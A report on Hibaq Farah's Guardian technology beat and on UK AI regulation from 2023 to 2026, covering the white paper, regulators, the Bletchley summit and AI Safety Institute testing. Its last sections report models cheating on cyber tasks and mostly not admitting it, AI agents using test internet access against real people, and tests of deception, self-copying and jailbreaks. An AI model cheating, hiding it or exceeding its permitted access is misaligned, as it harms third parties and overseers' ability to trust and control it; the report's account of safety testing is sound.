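# Hibaq Farah's Guardian reporting on UK AI regulation

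## Farah's work at the Guardian and the policy she covered

Hibaq Farah is a journalist from London who reported on technology, including artificial intelligence, for the Guardian in 2023 and moved to the New York Times at the start of 2024. In March 2023 the British government proposed that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own field, with no general AI law and no single AI regulator. By November it had also set up a state body to test the most advanced models and hosted an international summit on their risks. Throughout this period, politicians, researchers and campaigners argued over whether Britain should go further and legislate.

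The articles that bibliographies and press archives credit to Farah by name are about TikTok and Meta, not UK AI policy. Beyond those articles, only a few dates in her career are firmly established. The AI policy on her beat is documented in the government's own papers and in the arguments people made about them.

### From intern to technology reporter

Farah took a literature degree at SOAS University of London and joined the Guardian as an editorial intern in July 2019. She then won the paper's Scott Trust Bursary, which pays for postgraduate training in journalism, and earned a distinction in her master's in interactive journalism at City University. Her thesis was about TikTok and how Gen Z uses it. She worked on several of the Guardian's desks and became a general reporter, and later a technology reporter. Most of this comes from a staff note by Liriel Higa, director of audience for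 the New York Times opinion section, reproduced in *Guardian tech reporter Farah joining NY Times opinion desk* (Chris Roush, 2024) on Talking Biz News, a business journalism site.

Farah was probably still a general reporter when the government published its AI proposals on 29 March 2023, though she could have covered the launch in that role. Mariam Ahmed (2023), in *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*, announced her appointment on the same site on 20 August 2023, nearly five months after the proposals. Ahmed described the beat as AI, big tech, social media platforms and the internet generally, but gave no starting date. Trade sites often report an appointment some weeks after the journalist has begun, so Farah may have been in the job by early summer, but a five-month delay would be much more unusual.

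The other end of the period is clearer. Higa announced the move to New York on Friday 5 January 2024, which places Farah's Guardian technology reporting in 2023. The government settled its position on AI regulation only in February 2024, after she had gone. *TechScape* (2024), a Guardian technology newsletter, ran on 6 February under a headline about why the UK was so slow to regulate AI, and criticised ministers for finding £10m for regulators but doing very little else about the risks. The dates make it unlikely that Farah was involved in that criticism, though readers who remember her as the Guardian's technology reporter could easily connect her with it.

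Higa hired Farah to work in an opinion section as an editor on the audience team. Audience editors generally work on how articles reach readers through newsletters, search and social media. They do not normally write the columns or decide the paper's editorial position, so the job does not reveal her opinions.

### The articles that carry her name

Farah's best-documented Guardian story is an investigation from 20 December 2023, *TikTok allowing under-13s to keep accounts on the platform, investigation suggests* (Farah and Milmo, 2023). It reported that TikTok's moderators had instructions to leave under-13s on the platform if the children claimed a parent oversaw the account, although TikTok's own minimum age is 13. In one case the Guardian had seen, a user who gave their age as 12 in the account's biography stayed on the platform because the profile said their parents managed the account.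 The evidence included an internal communication from that autumn involving a quality analyst at the company.

The Benton Institute's *Hibaq Farah* page, part of an American digest of communications policy news, lists two more stories. One, also based on TikTok's internal messages, reported that some moderators were told in the autumn to take no negative action against more than 60 accounts connected with Amazon, because Amazon advertised heavily on the platform. The other was about Canada, where Meta had begun blocking news on its platforms in August 2023 after long negotiations with the government over the Online News Act. Farah looked at how the block affected people trying to follow the country's worst wildfire season.

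In both TikTok stories, the company's own messages reveal an exception to one of its rules. The stories presumably came from the investigation into TikTok moderation that, according to Higa, Farah led. In the staff note, Higa also mentioned Farah's work on recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or post a user sees next, and said such systems can be "harmful".

Recommender systems are a form of AI, and they worried British politicians long before chatbots did. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a House of Commons committee that raised concerns about biased systems in 2016, when many people suspected social media algorithms of manipulating them. In 2018, a House of Lords committee returned to algorithmic bias, privacy and the dominance of a few technology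 companies. Farah's known stories belong to this older set of concerns about platforms. The government's 2023 AI proposals and the later argument about the most powerful models were a separate subject, involving different officials and laws.

Other Guardian reporters covered that subject. The references of *AI Safety Summit 2023* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, list the Guardian's summit stories of 1 November under the names of Kiran Stacey and Dan Milmo. The Guardian's *UK cybersecurity agency warns of chatbot ‘prompt injection’ attacks* (2023) is harder to attribute. It reports a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that people could manipulate chatbots through the text they feed them. The story covers Farah's beat and came out on 30 August, ten days after the notice of her appointment, but the summary that circulates elsewhere has no byline, and the matching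 beat is not enough to attribute the story to her.

Even a confirmed byline would not establish Farah's own views on AI policy. A news reporter chooses whom to contact and what to put in the first paragraph, and readers may fairly judge those choices, but the opinions she quotes belong to the campaigners and ministers who expressed them. In commentary, writers argue for their own views. On the day the government published its plans, Will Dunn argued in the New Statesman, in *There is no chance the government will regulate AI*, that ministers intended light-touch regulation of a technology politicians did not understand. No comparable commentary by Farah on AI policy has come to light.

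### White papers, guidance and duties

The UK government published its March 2023 proposals in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper sets out proposed policy, often for consultation, and has no legal force of its own. Ministers invite comments and, some months later, publish a response confirming or changing the plan. If the plan needs new law, they must then take a bill through Parliament.

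Much of the later dispute depends on how guidance differs from a statutory duty. A regulator issues guidance to explain how it reads the law or how it would like firms to behave. A firm may depart from guidance, but it takes some risk if the underlying law applies to it. A statutory duty comes from an Act of Parliament and is binding. Parliament can impose one on companies or on a regulator, for instance by requiring the regulator to take certain principles into account.

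A government can rely on an existing regulator and still pass binding law, as the UK did for social media. In April 2019 ministers proposed a new regulator for online harms. They later dropped that idea, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, and amended the Online Safety Bill to give the powers to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. The bill became law in October 2023, and Ofcom enforces the statutory duties it places on platforms such as TikTok, including duties to protect children. For AI, the government also relied on existing regulators but did not pass an equivalent Act.

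That preference, which this report calls the regulator-led approach, was several years old by 2023. The 2018 Lords committee had found existing regulation sufficient and thought the real risks of AI were more mundane than talk of superintelligence suggested. After Britain left the EU, Boris Johnson's government wanted lighter rules than Brussels was planning and called its approach "pro-innovation". Its 2021 National AI Strategy suggested that regulators should keep governing AI where it is used. Under this approach, a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants answers to the financial regulator for the scoring, but the company that built the model answers to no AI regulator for building it.

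The strategy also acknowledged that regulators in different sectors might contradict one another and that their remits might overlap, placing needless burdens on firms. Ministers promised a white paper the following year to consider whether rules across all sectors would be better. In July 2022 they published a shorter policy paper instead. Ritchie and colleagues write that ministers used it to ask regulators to concentrate on high risks over hypothetical ones, to coordinate, and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. The white paper was delayed until 2023, and by then the technology had changed.

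The term "frontier AI" came into British policy with that change. The government uses it for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day, so a model that qualified in 2023 no longer does once better ones exist. General-purpose models are hard to fit into a system that sorts AI by field of use, because the same model can draft a contract and answer a medical question.

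### From ChatGPT to January 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to Wikipedia. The prototype chatbot was built on the company's GPT-3 family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Users were impressed by how articulate it was on many subjects, but soon noticed that its facts were unreliable. UK officials had been drafting their AI policy with narrower tools in mind. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

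The white paper came out fifteen days later, on 29 March. The same day, the press reported the best-known open letter of the period, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had dated 22 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted the laboratories to use it to agree on safety protocols that outside experts could audit. If the companies did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, which had more than a thousand signatures when the news broke.

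British ministers and the letter's signatories were largely addressing different issues. The white paper covered how people use AI in fields such as banking, medicine and broadcasting. Its point-of-use approach deliberately left out the training of new models, which was the subject of the letter. A reader could fully accept the white paper's reasoning on loan scoring and still think the letter raised a problem that the white paper did not address.

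Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers on the social effects of language models also objected to the letter, saying it focused on imagined future minds and overlooked harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. The major laboratories did not adopt the pause.

The government responded to the worry about powerful models with a testing programme rather than a moratorium. During 2023 it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to evaluate their risks, and in November it turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. On 31 August 2023, eleven days after the notice of Farah's appointment, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report calling for an AI-specific law in the next session of Parliament. Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation* (2023)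 reported that the committee feared other countries' laws would leave Britain behind, and that time was running out to pass a British law before 2025.

The main event of the autumn was the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The technology department reported on it to MPs a week later in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement on UK Parliament's website. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including human rights groups and trade union bodies, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to call it a missed opportunity. Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out their complaint in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*: large companies dominated a closed-door event that gave speculative risks priority over threats "in the here and now". The signatories' criticism of the British government was close to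 the one Gebru and her colleagues had made of the pause letter in the spring.

The European Union reached political agreement on its AI Act in December. In *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, written for Amnesty International, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman called the agreement a landmark but said it fell well short of protecting the most marginalised people. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, appeared before the Commons committee on 13 December, a week before the Guardian published Farah and Milmo's TikTok investigation. The law lecturer Jaspal Kaur Sadhu Singh, reviewing the year, noted that the UK government had no plans for a dedicated AI law and would respond to the white paper consultation in 2024. The response had still not appeared on 5 January, when Higa told her staff that Farah was joining them.

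## How the 2023 white paper divided AI among existing regulators

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, described AI by two properties that make it hard to regulate. A system is adaptive if it learns from data and picks up patterns that people cannot easily see, which makes its results hard to explain. It is autonomous if it can make decisions without a person intending or controlling each one, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Ministers did not need a legal definition of AI because they were not proposing a law. Regulators could write narrower definitions for their own fields, and the government would monitor whether these diverged.

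Ministers argued that an AI system's risk depends on how people use it. A chatbot that answers customers of an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Even in critical infrastructure, a tool that spots superficial scratches on machinery may be fairly harmless. They concluded that existing regulators should judge the risks in the settings they already knew, and that a new AI regulator for the whole economy would cause confusion and probably clash with them.

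### Principles, guidance and central functions

The government gave regulators five principles, building on those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible for it should keep checking its risks for as long as it is in use.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
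- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Each regulator would work out which principles mattered for the uses of AI in its field, then publish guidance on how they fitted the law it already enforced and how to comply. The medicines regulator, for example, was already planning guidance on how makers of AI medical devices could meet existing product safety law. Where several regulators covered the same use of AI, ministers wanted them to write joint guidance. Ministers also accepted that the principles could conflict. A regulator may struggle to tell whether an algorithm is fair without sensitive personal data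 about the people it judges, and would have to decide for itself how much weight to give fairness and privacy.

The government kept some jobs for itself, which it called central functions. Officials would monitor whether the scheme was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, and look ahead for new ones. They would also give regulators guidance and help resolve serious inconsistencies between them. They planned to offer businesses advice and a "sandbox", a programme in which regulators help a company bring a new product to market. This central team was meant to catch risks that no single regulator was responsible for. It could propose a change to a regulator's remit, but it was not a regulator and could not give companies orders.

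### Why the principles had no legal force

Ministers issued the principles without legislation because they thought rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would be slow to change as the technology developed. They also wanted evidence from a trial period. The plan had a weakness that some regulators had already raised in the consultation on the earlier policy paper. They told the government that they might have no legal basis for considering the principles, because a regulator can act only within the purposes and powers Parliament has given it.

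As a remedy, ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, though it could still conclude that its field needed no action. The duty would have given hesitant regulators a mandate and made inaction harder to hide. It would not have bound companies or, by itself, given regulators new powers to inspect models or fine their makers. Ministers reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without it.

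### An illustration: a CV-screening tool that rejects women

In this invented example, a retailer buys a tool from a software company to sort CVs for jobs at its head office. The tool shortlists 60 of the 200 men and 30 of the 200 women who apply, and the retailer automatically rejects everyone else.

The main law is the Equality Act 2010, which protects job applicants as well as employees. If the tool marks candidates down because they are women, that is direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. More probably, the tool has learned from past hiring to favour something that looks neutral, such as a career without breaks. A practice like this, applied to everyone, is indirect discrimination if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it.

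A rejected woman would take her claim to an employment tribunal. She would have to show that the tool put women at a disadvantage and that it put her at that disadvantage too. Under the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *Essop v Home Office*, she would not have to prove why the tool favoured men. The retailer would then have to show that using the tool was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as handling many applications consistently. It would probably struggle to show this if it had never tested the tool or had ignored a less skewed alternative.

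Getting that far is the hard part, because the applicant has only a rejection email, while the retailer has the figures of 60 and 30. Data protection law entitles her to her own data and some information about how an automated decision works, but not to the other 399 applicants' results. *AI and employment*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that tribunals have heard very few cases about AI at work, so neither side has much precedent to rely on.

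Data protection law also limits the automatic rejection itself. In 2023, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, prohibited fully automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects, with a few exceptions. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised this rule. Employers now have more freedom to automate decisions, provided that they tell the applicant and let her contest the decision and request human review.

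Two regulators could act against the retailer. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act and can investigate an employer, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can issue orders and fines under data protection law. The white paper gave a similar hypothetical example about a recruitment company, in which both bodies worked with the inspectorate for employment agencies to write guidance on checking suppliers, measuring bias and handling complaints. That guidance might have led the retailer to test the tool before buying it. It would not have helped the rejected applicant much, because the scheme created no new rights or routes to redress.

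The software company is much harder to hold liable, because the applicant's discrimination claim is against the employer. The Equality Act also covers anyone who knowingly helps another person to discriminate, but a developer that never measured its tool's results by sex can plausibly say it did not know. The ICO could pursue the company over the developer's handling of applicants' data, and the retailer could sue for breach of contract, though any damages would go to the retailer. In the white paper, ministers recognised the problem of dividing liability along the supply chain but decided it was too soon to act. They argued that too much liability for the buyers of AI could deter them from using it, and that too much for the makers of general-purpose models could hamper innovation.

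### Three assessments from 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, examined the scheme in *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023). It proposed judging the scheme by its coverage, capability and urgency. Coverage meant whether the principles would apply across the whole economy. The institute found large gaps in recruitment and employment, education, policing, retail and the work of government departments, where no single regulator had clear overall responsibility for AI.

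To see how much this mattered, it commissioned the law firm AWO to analyse three invented cases: a tool that managed workers' shifts, a lender that analysed biometric data in mortgage applications, and a benefits chatbot run by the Department for Work and Pensions. AWO assumed the government's plans had gone ahead.

| | Shift management | Mortgage application | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
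| Legal requirements before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Chance a regulator prevents the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Person's ability to find out and prove it | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Using that right in practice | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant was best protected because the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers over one sector and a free ombudsman handles complaints. The worker had to rely on the ICO and the EHRC, and then on a tribunal or court. AWO thought the two regulators lacked the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably. The woman in the CV example is, if anything, worse off than AWO's worker, because some of the employment protections AWO counted apply only to people who already have the job.

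Capability meant whether regulators had the powers and money to apply the principles. Some, including those for education, could not compel organisations to hand over data. The institute also warned that regulators might set a principle aside if it seemed to conflict with their statutory duties. It supported a duty to have regard to the principles but thought the government's version too weak, because a regulator could satisfy it by stating that it had considered them. It wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set targets. It also pointed out that most regulators look at products where people use them, so they may never reach the developer best placed to fix a fault.

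The institute considered the problem urgent because it expected the first version of the scheme in mid-2024, by which time companies would have built new and risky models into everyday services. It called for legislation on foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on) and for mandatory reporting by their developers.

The UK government replied to many of these points in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation, which shares the white paper's title. It largely accepted the criticisms about coverage and capability, and promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits. It had also recruited a team to assess risks across sectors, and it announced money for regulators. The government did not agree to a statutory duty, because ministers still valued the flexibility of acting without one, but said it would "keep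 this under review". The institute had opposed an earlier bill's relaxation of the rules on automated decisions. Ministers defended relaxing them, arguing that the existing rules were confusing and discouraged useful technology.

Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation that had developed the idea behind the Online Safety Bill, said the plan was "fundamentally flawed" because it would let risks emerge in each sector before that sector's regulator dealt with them. It argued that the harms would be entrenched by the time regulators had gathered and reviewed their evidence. It wanted ministers to follow the precautionary principle as British risk officials had set it out in 2002. That version applies when there is good reason to expect harm but the risk is too uncertain to measure with confidence. It lets business go ahead under safeguards, whereas a cruder version would ban the activity.

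Carnegie also pointed to section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which already applies to developers. It makes anyone who designs or supplies an article for use at work responsible for testing that it is safe, and in 2018 the government confirmed to Parliament that this includes AI software. This puts the cost of testing on the company that created the risk, and it is hard to see why the white paper did not give it more attention. But the duty concerns health and safety, so while it would apply to software that steers a warehouse robot into a worker, it would do little about a hiring tool that shortlists too few women.

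Ministers disagreed with Carnegie about timing. They accepted in the 2024 response that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and they set out a case for future binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models. But they argued that acting before anyone properly understood the risks could sacrifice benefits and leave the government less able to adapt. Carnegie's principle was designed for decisions that must be made before the evidence is complete, and the government's argument did not really address that problem.

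Roberts, Babuta and colleagues were more sympathetic to regulation by sector in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023). They thought it suited AI, whose risks vary so much with context, and had already produced useful experiments, such as the ICO's sandbox and national police guidance on live facial recognition. They also noted that the EU had to revise its draft AI Act when large language models became prominent, a problem that a more flexible system might avoid.

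They worried that the government was dividing the work among regulators while weakening some and giving none of them new powers or money. The data bill then before Parliament would have required government approval for the ICO's codes of practice. General-purpose models added to the problem, because regulators might interpret the principles differently and companies could look for the easiest way to comply. The white paper acknowledged that no single regulator was likely to cover large language models, but ministers thought it was too early for rules specific to them. Roberts and colleagues added that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some of the relevant policy areas, and that Scotland's emphasis on ethical technology could clash with the UK government's emphasis on innovation.

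They recommended putting the principles on a statutory footing immediately, which they said would give regulators greater powers. That probably overestimates the duty ministers had in mind, since a regulator can take a principle into account and still have no right to see a developer's data. The government declined to legislate but responded with the new funding and a steering committee of officials and regulators to improve coordination.

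### What the regulators did with it

The funding was £10 million, for research and practical tools such as new ways of examining AI systems. Split evenly among 13 regulators, it would give each about £770,000. The UK government's announcement of 6 February 2024, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, also mentioned the £100 million already committed to the AI Safety Institute, which is not a regulator.

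Ministers also asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each plan was to cover the risks in the regulator's field, what it was doing about them, how its skills compared with those it needed, and its work for the next 12 months. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, counted 12 plans on the deadline. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) listed 13 on 1 May, including those from the Bank of England, the nuclear regulator and the schools inspectorate.

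Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK regulatory outlook May 2024* (2024) noted that the plans varied widely. The regulators of communications, financial conduct, data protection and competition already worked together in a forum on digital regulation, and some had been issuing guidance on AI for years, so their plans partly described work that began before the white paper. Malcolm Dowden, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said existing regulators were having to find the limits of their remits and work out when to cooperate.

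The EHRC, whose plan matters most for the CV example, was among the most candid regulators. It said it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it wished, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. It would concentrate on a few subjects, including AI in recruitment, but Slaughter and May's *Equality in AI* reported that it had no plans for dedicated guidance on the white paper's principles, again for lack of resources. Yet the white paper's recruitment example had depended on the EHRC helping to write such guidance.

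The EHRC's staffing helps explain the decision. In June 2023 the minister Maria Caulfield told Parliament that 20 to 25 people at the commission spent part of their time on AI (Parallel Parliament, *Government Equalities Office*, 2023). They had to consider employers, public services and every other field that equality law covers. The EHRC wrote in its 2023–24 annual report that its budget had not kept pace with inflation in recent years and that it had put aside work it would have liked to do.

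### The scheme in 2026

Britain still divides AI among its existing regulators, and the five principles still have no statutory force. When the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on 4 February 2026, at least 13 regulators had responsibilities related to AI, but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, told the committee that resources were the greatest obstacle, much as the commission had said two years earlier. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought that any new legislation late in the year would be limited to subjects such as copyright and the most advanced models, which would leave the rules for CV-screening tools unchanged.

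Researchers continue to find the gaps that critics described in 2023. *Regulating AI at Work*, a June 2026 policy brief from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, concluded that existing workplace rules leave the harms of managing people by algorithm largely unaddressed, and proposed eight options for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms AI assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

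## How the Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute tested advanced models

Hospitals, banks and schools can all use the same general-purpose model, but in 2023 no British regulator was responsible for examining such models before their release, and few if any had the expertise. The government wanted the most powerful models tested before the public could use them, so it set up a second body to do this.

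Two people involved explained the reasoning to MPs on 8 November 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, welcomed companies' own testing but said they were rushing to market and should not be "marking their own homework". Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley Park summit for the prime minister, said private companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. He thought most uses of AI enlarged problems that regulators already handled, so regulators needed skills more than new powers. He made an exception for general-purpose AI, because small firms that build products on such a model lack the resources to check it themselves, and he wanted the scrutiny to fall on its developer.

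### A research team inside government

Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its spending was subject to the usual Treasury controls.

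At first the Taskforce was also meant to help Britain adopt AI. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, when Hibaq Farah was already covering technology for the Guardian. Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security.

Hogarth published the first progress report the same day. When he arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its research team had more than 50 years of combined experience. The Taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its outside partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release.

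By its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce had 150 years of combined experience and 11 partner organisations. These figures show that Hogarth could hire quickly even though he could not match company salaries, but they do not measure how well the team could test a model. The Taskforce had also helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for Bristol that would let government researchers run larger experiments. Several large companies had promised access to their models in June, but four months later the Taskforce was still working with them to secure it.

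### What the Bletchley Park summit agreed

On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm if people deliberately misused it or failed to control it. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe. The declaration was not a treaty, and Clifford confirmed to MPs that it created no formal obligations.

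The countries also agreed to a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. Clifford compared it loosely to the work of the UN's climate panel. The report would summarise existing research without recommending policy, so that governments could argue from the same evidence.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among them. Clifford said the organisers had always planned this session for like-minded countries with a history of security cooperation, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, praised the summit as a major diplomatic achievement,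 partly on the mistaken grounds that China had signed the commitment on testing before release.

Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before releasing them, but the published text does not commit any company to hand over a model. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and said that testing should happen both before and after release. They also expected governments to ensure that models developed in their own countries were tested. Most of the companies were American, so Britain would depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developers.

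Also on 2 November, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new body took over the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work on using AI in public services. Hogarth remained chair. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed the money.

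### The complaint about present harms

The open letter to Sunak before the summit, which the Trades Union Congress helped to coordinate, gave examples of harms its signatories thought he was neglecting, such as workers being fired by algorithm and lenders profiling people by postcode. In Cantwell-Corn's account of the letter, Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that automated decisions by British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias. In Amnesty International's *UK* statement on the opening day, Damini Satija said the agenda favoured the technology industry, and noted that Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters only a week earlier. The campaign group The Citizens, in *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat*, objected to the platform he was giving Elon Musk and accused Musk's social network of spreading hate speech and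 electoral disinformation.

Mian told the committee that the supposed split between present and future risks was "massively oversold". Civil society groups had attended the summit, and he and Clifford both counted bias as a safety issue. One Taskforce demonstration there showed a model giving less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Clifford also rejected the charge that large companies had captured the policy, saying that they, and not small businesses, had to open their models to testing.

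This was a fair answer to the claim that the summit ignored bias, but it was less convincing on priorities, since Clifford accepted that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Mian whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) before the elections due the following year. Mian said he would have to come back to him. The government had spent months preparing for models that did not yet exist, but its senior official could not answer a basic question about a tool people were already using. Scrutiny of the companies was also voluntary, so they had some say over its terms, unlike the unions and campaigners.

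### How the Institute tests a model

Before testing a model, the Institute needs an agreement with its developer. Clifford described these agreements as "hugely complex", because they have to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security on both sides. One term bars the company from using the testers' questions to train later models. Without it, the next model might learn ways to plan an attack from the officials' questions.

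The testers then try the model in the form the public will get. If the company plans to offer only a chatbot, the testers may get only the chatbot. If customers can train the model further on their own data, the testers need to try that too, and if anyone can download the model, they need all of it. In 2023 the government did not ask for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Clifford said the tests did not need them because companies did not give them to the public. But a thief might obtain the weights, and tests through a chatbot cannot fully show what someone could do with a stolen copy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) mentioned insecure weights as a route to misuse.

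The same paper set out four areas for the first evaluations:

- Misuse: whether the model would give real help to someone planning a cyber-attack, a chemical or biological weapon, or a disinformation campaign.
- Effects on society: whether it produces biased results, manipulates people, or harms their privacy or mental health. The Institute expected to do some of this work after release, using reports of incidents.
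- Safeguards: how easily a determined user can get past the protections the developer has built in.
- Loss of control: whether the model can deceive the people running it, copy itself to other computers, or resist their attempts to intervene.

The Institute's tests have no pass mark. It does not certify models as safe and has no say in whether a company releases one. It planned to share its findings, where appropriate, with ministers, regulators, developers, other governments and the public, but the AI Security Institute later acknowledged that it had shared them mainly within government and with AI companies in its first two years. Regulators might learn something useful about models used by firms in their sector, but outside researchers usually could not check the results.

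If a developer refuses access, the Institute cannot make it cooperate. The Labour MP Dawn Butler pressed Clifford on this at the November hearing, and he said the testing deal was "not a law" and that companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". Refusing was not an offence and carried no fine. The Institute also cannot stop a company that grants access from releasing a model it has learned has a serious fault.

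Clifford also said in his evidence that OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. He considered this responsible, but thought it had worked only because the company had no serious rival at the time. With competitors close behind, each further month of testing would delay sales by a month. He used this to argue for government testing, but it is at least as good an argument against relying on companies to volunteer for it.

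### Findings from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. After Hogarth's first year, it had more than 30 technical researchers. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It remains a directorate of the science department, so it has no legal independence from ministers.

The Institute published its first public analysis of trends on 18 December 2025, based on tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* gives some of the main results. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber-security tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. Some managed expert tasks that would previously have required a decade of experience.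 Safeguards also improved. The Institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's protections on many subjects, but now needed several hours. That would stop a casual user, but probably not a well-organised group. The Institute published combined results to show the trend, so they are little help to a buyer comparing different companies' models.

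In 2026 the Institute published some less reassuring findings. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five frontier models the Institute tested on cyber tasks had cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The Institute also found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Institute can test open-weight models without a company's permission, but by then everyone else can download them too. Early access to closed models therefore gives the government a few months' notice of what many more people will be able to do.

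Testing has itself become dangerous. In August 2026 the Institute disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) had used their internet access during a cyber test to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October the AI Security Institute explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test design, and could resume most of its work.

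### The interruption of access in 2026

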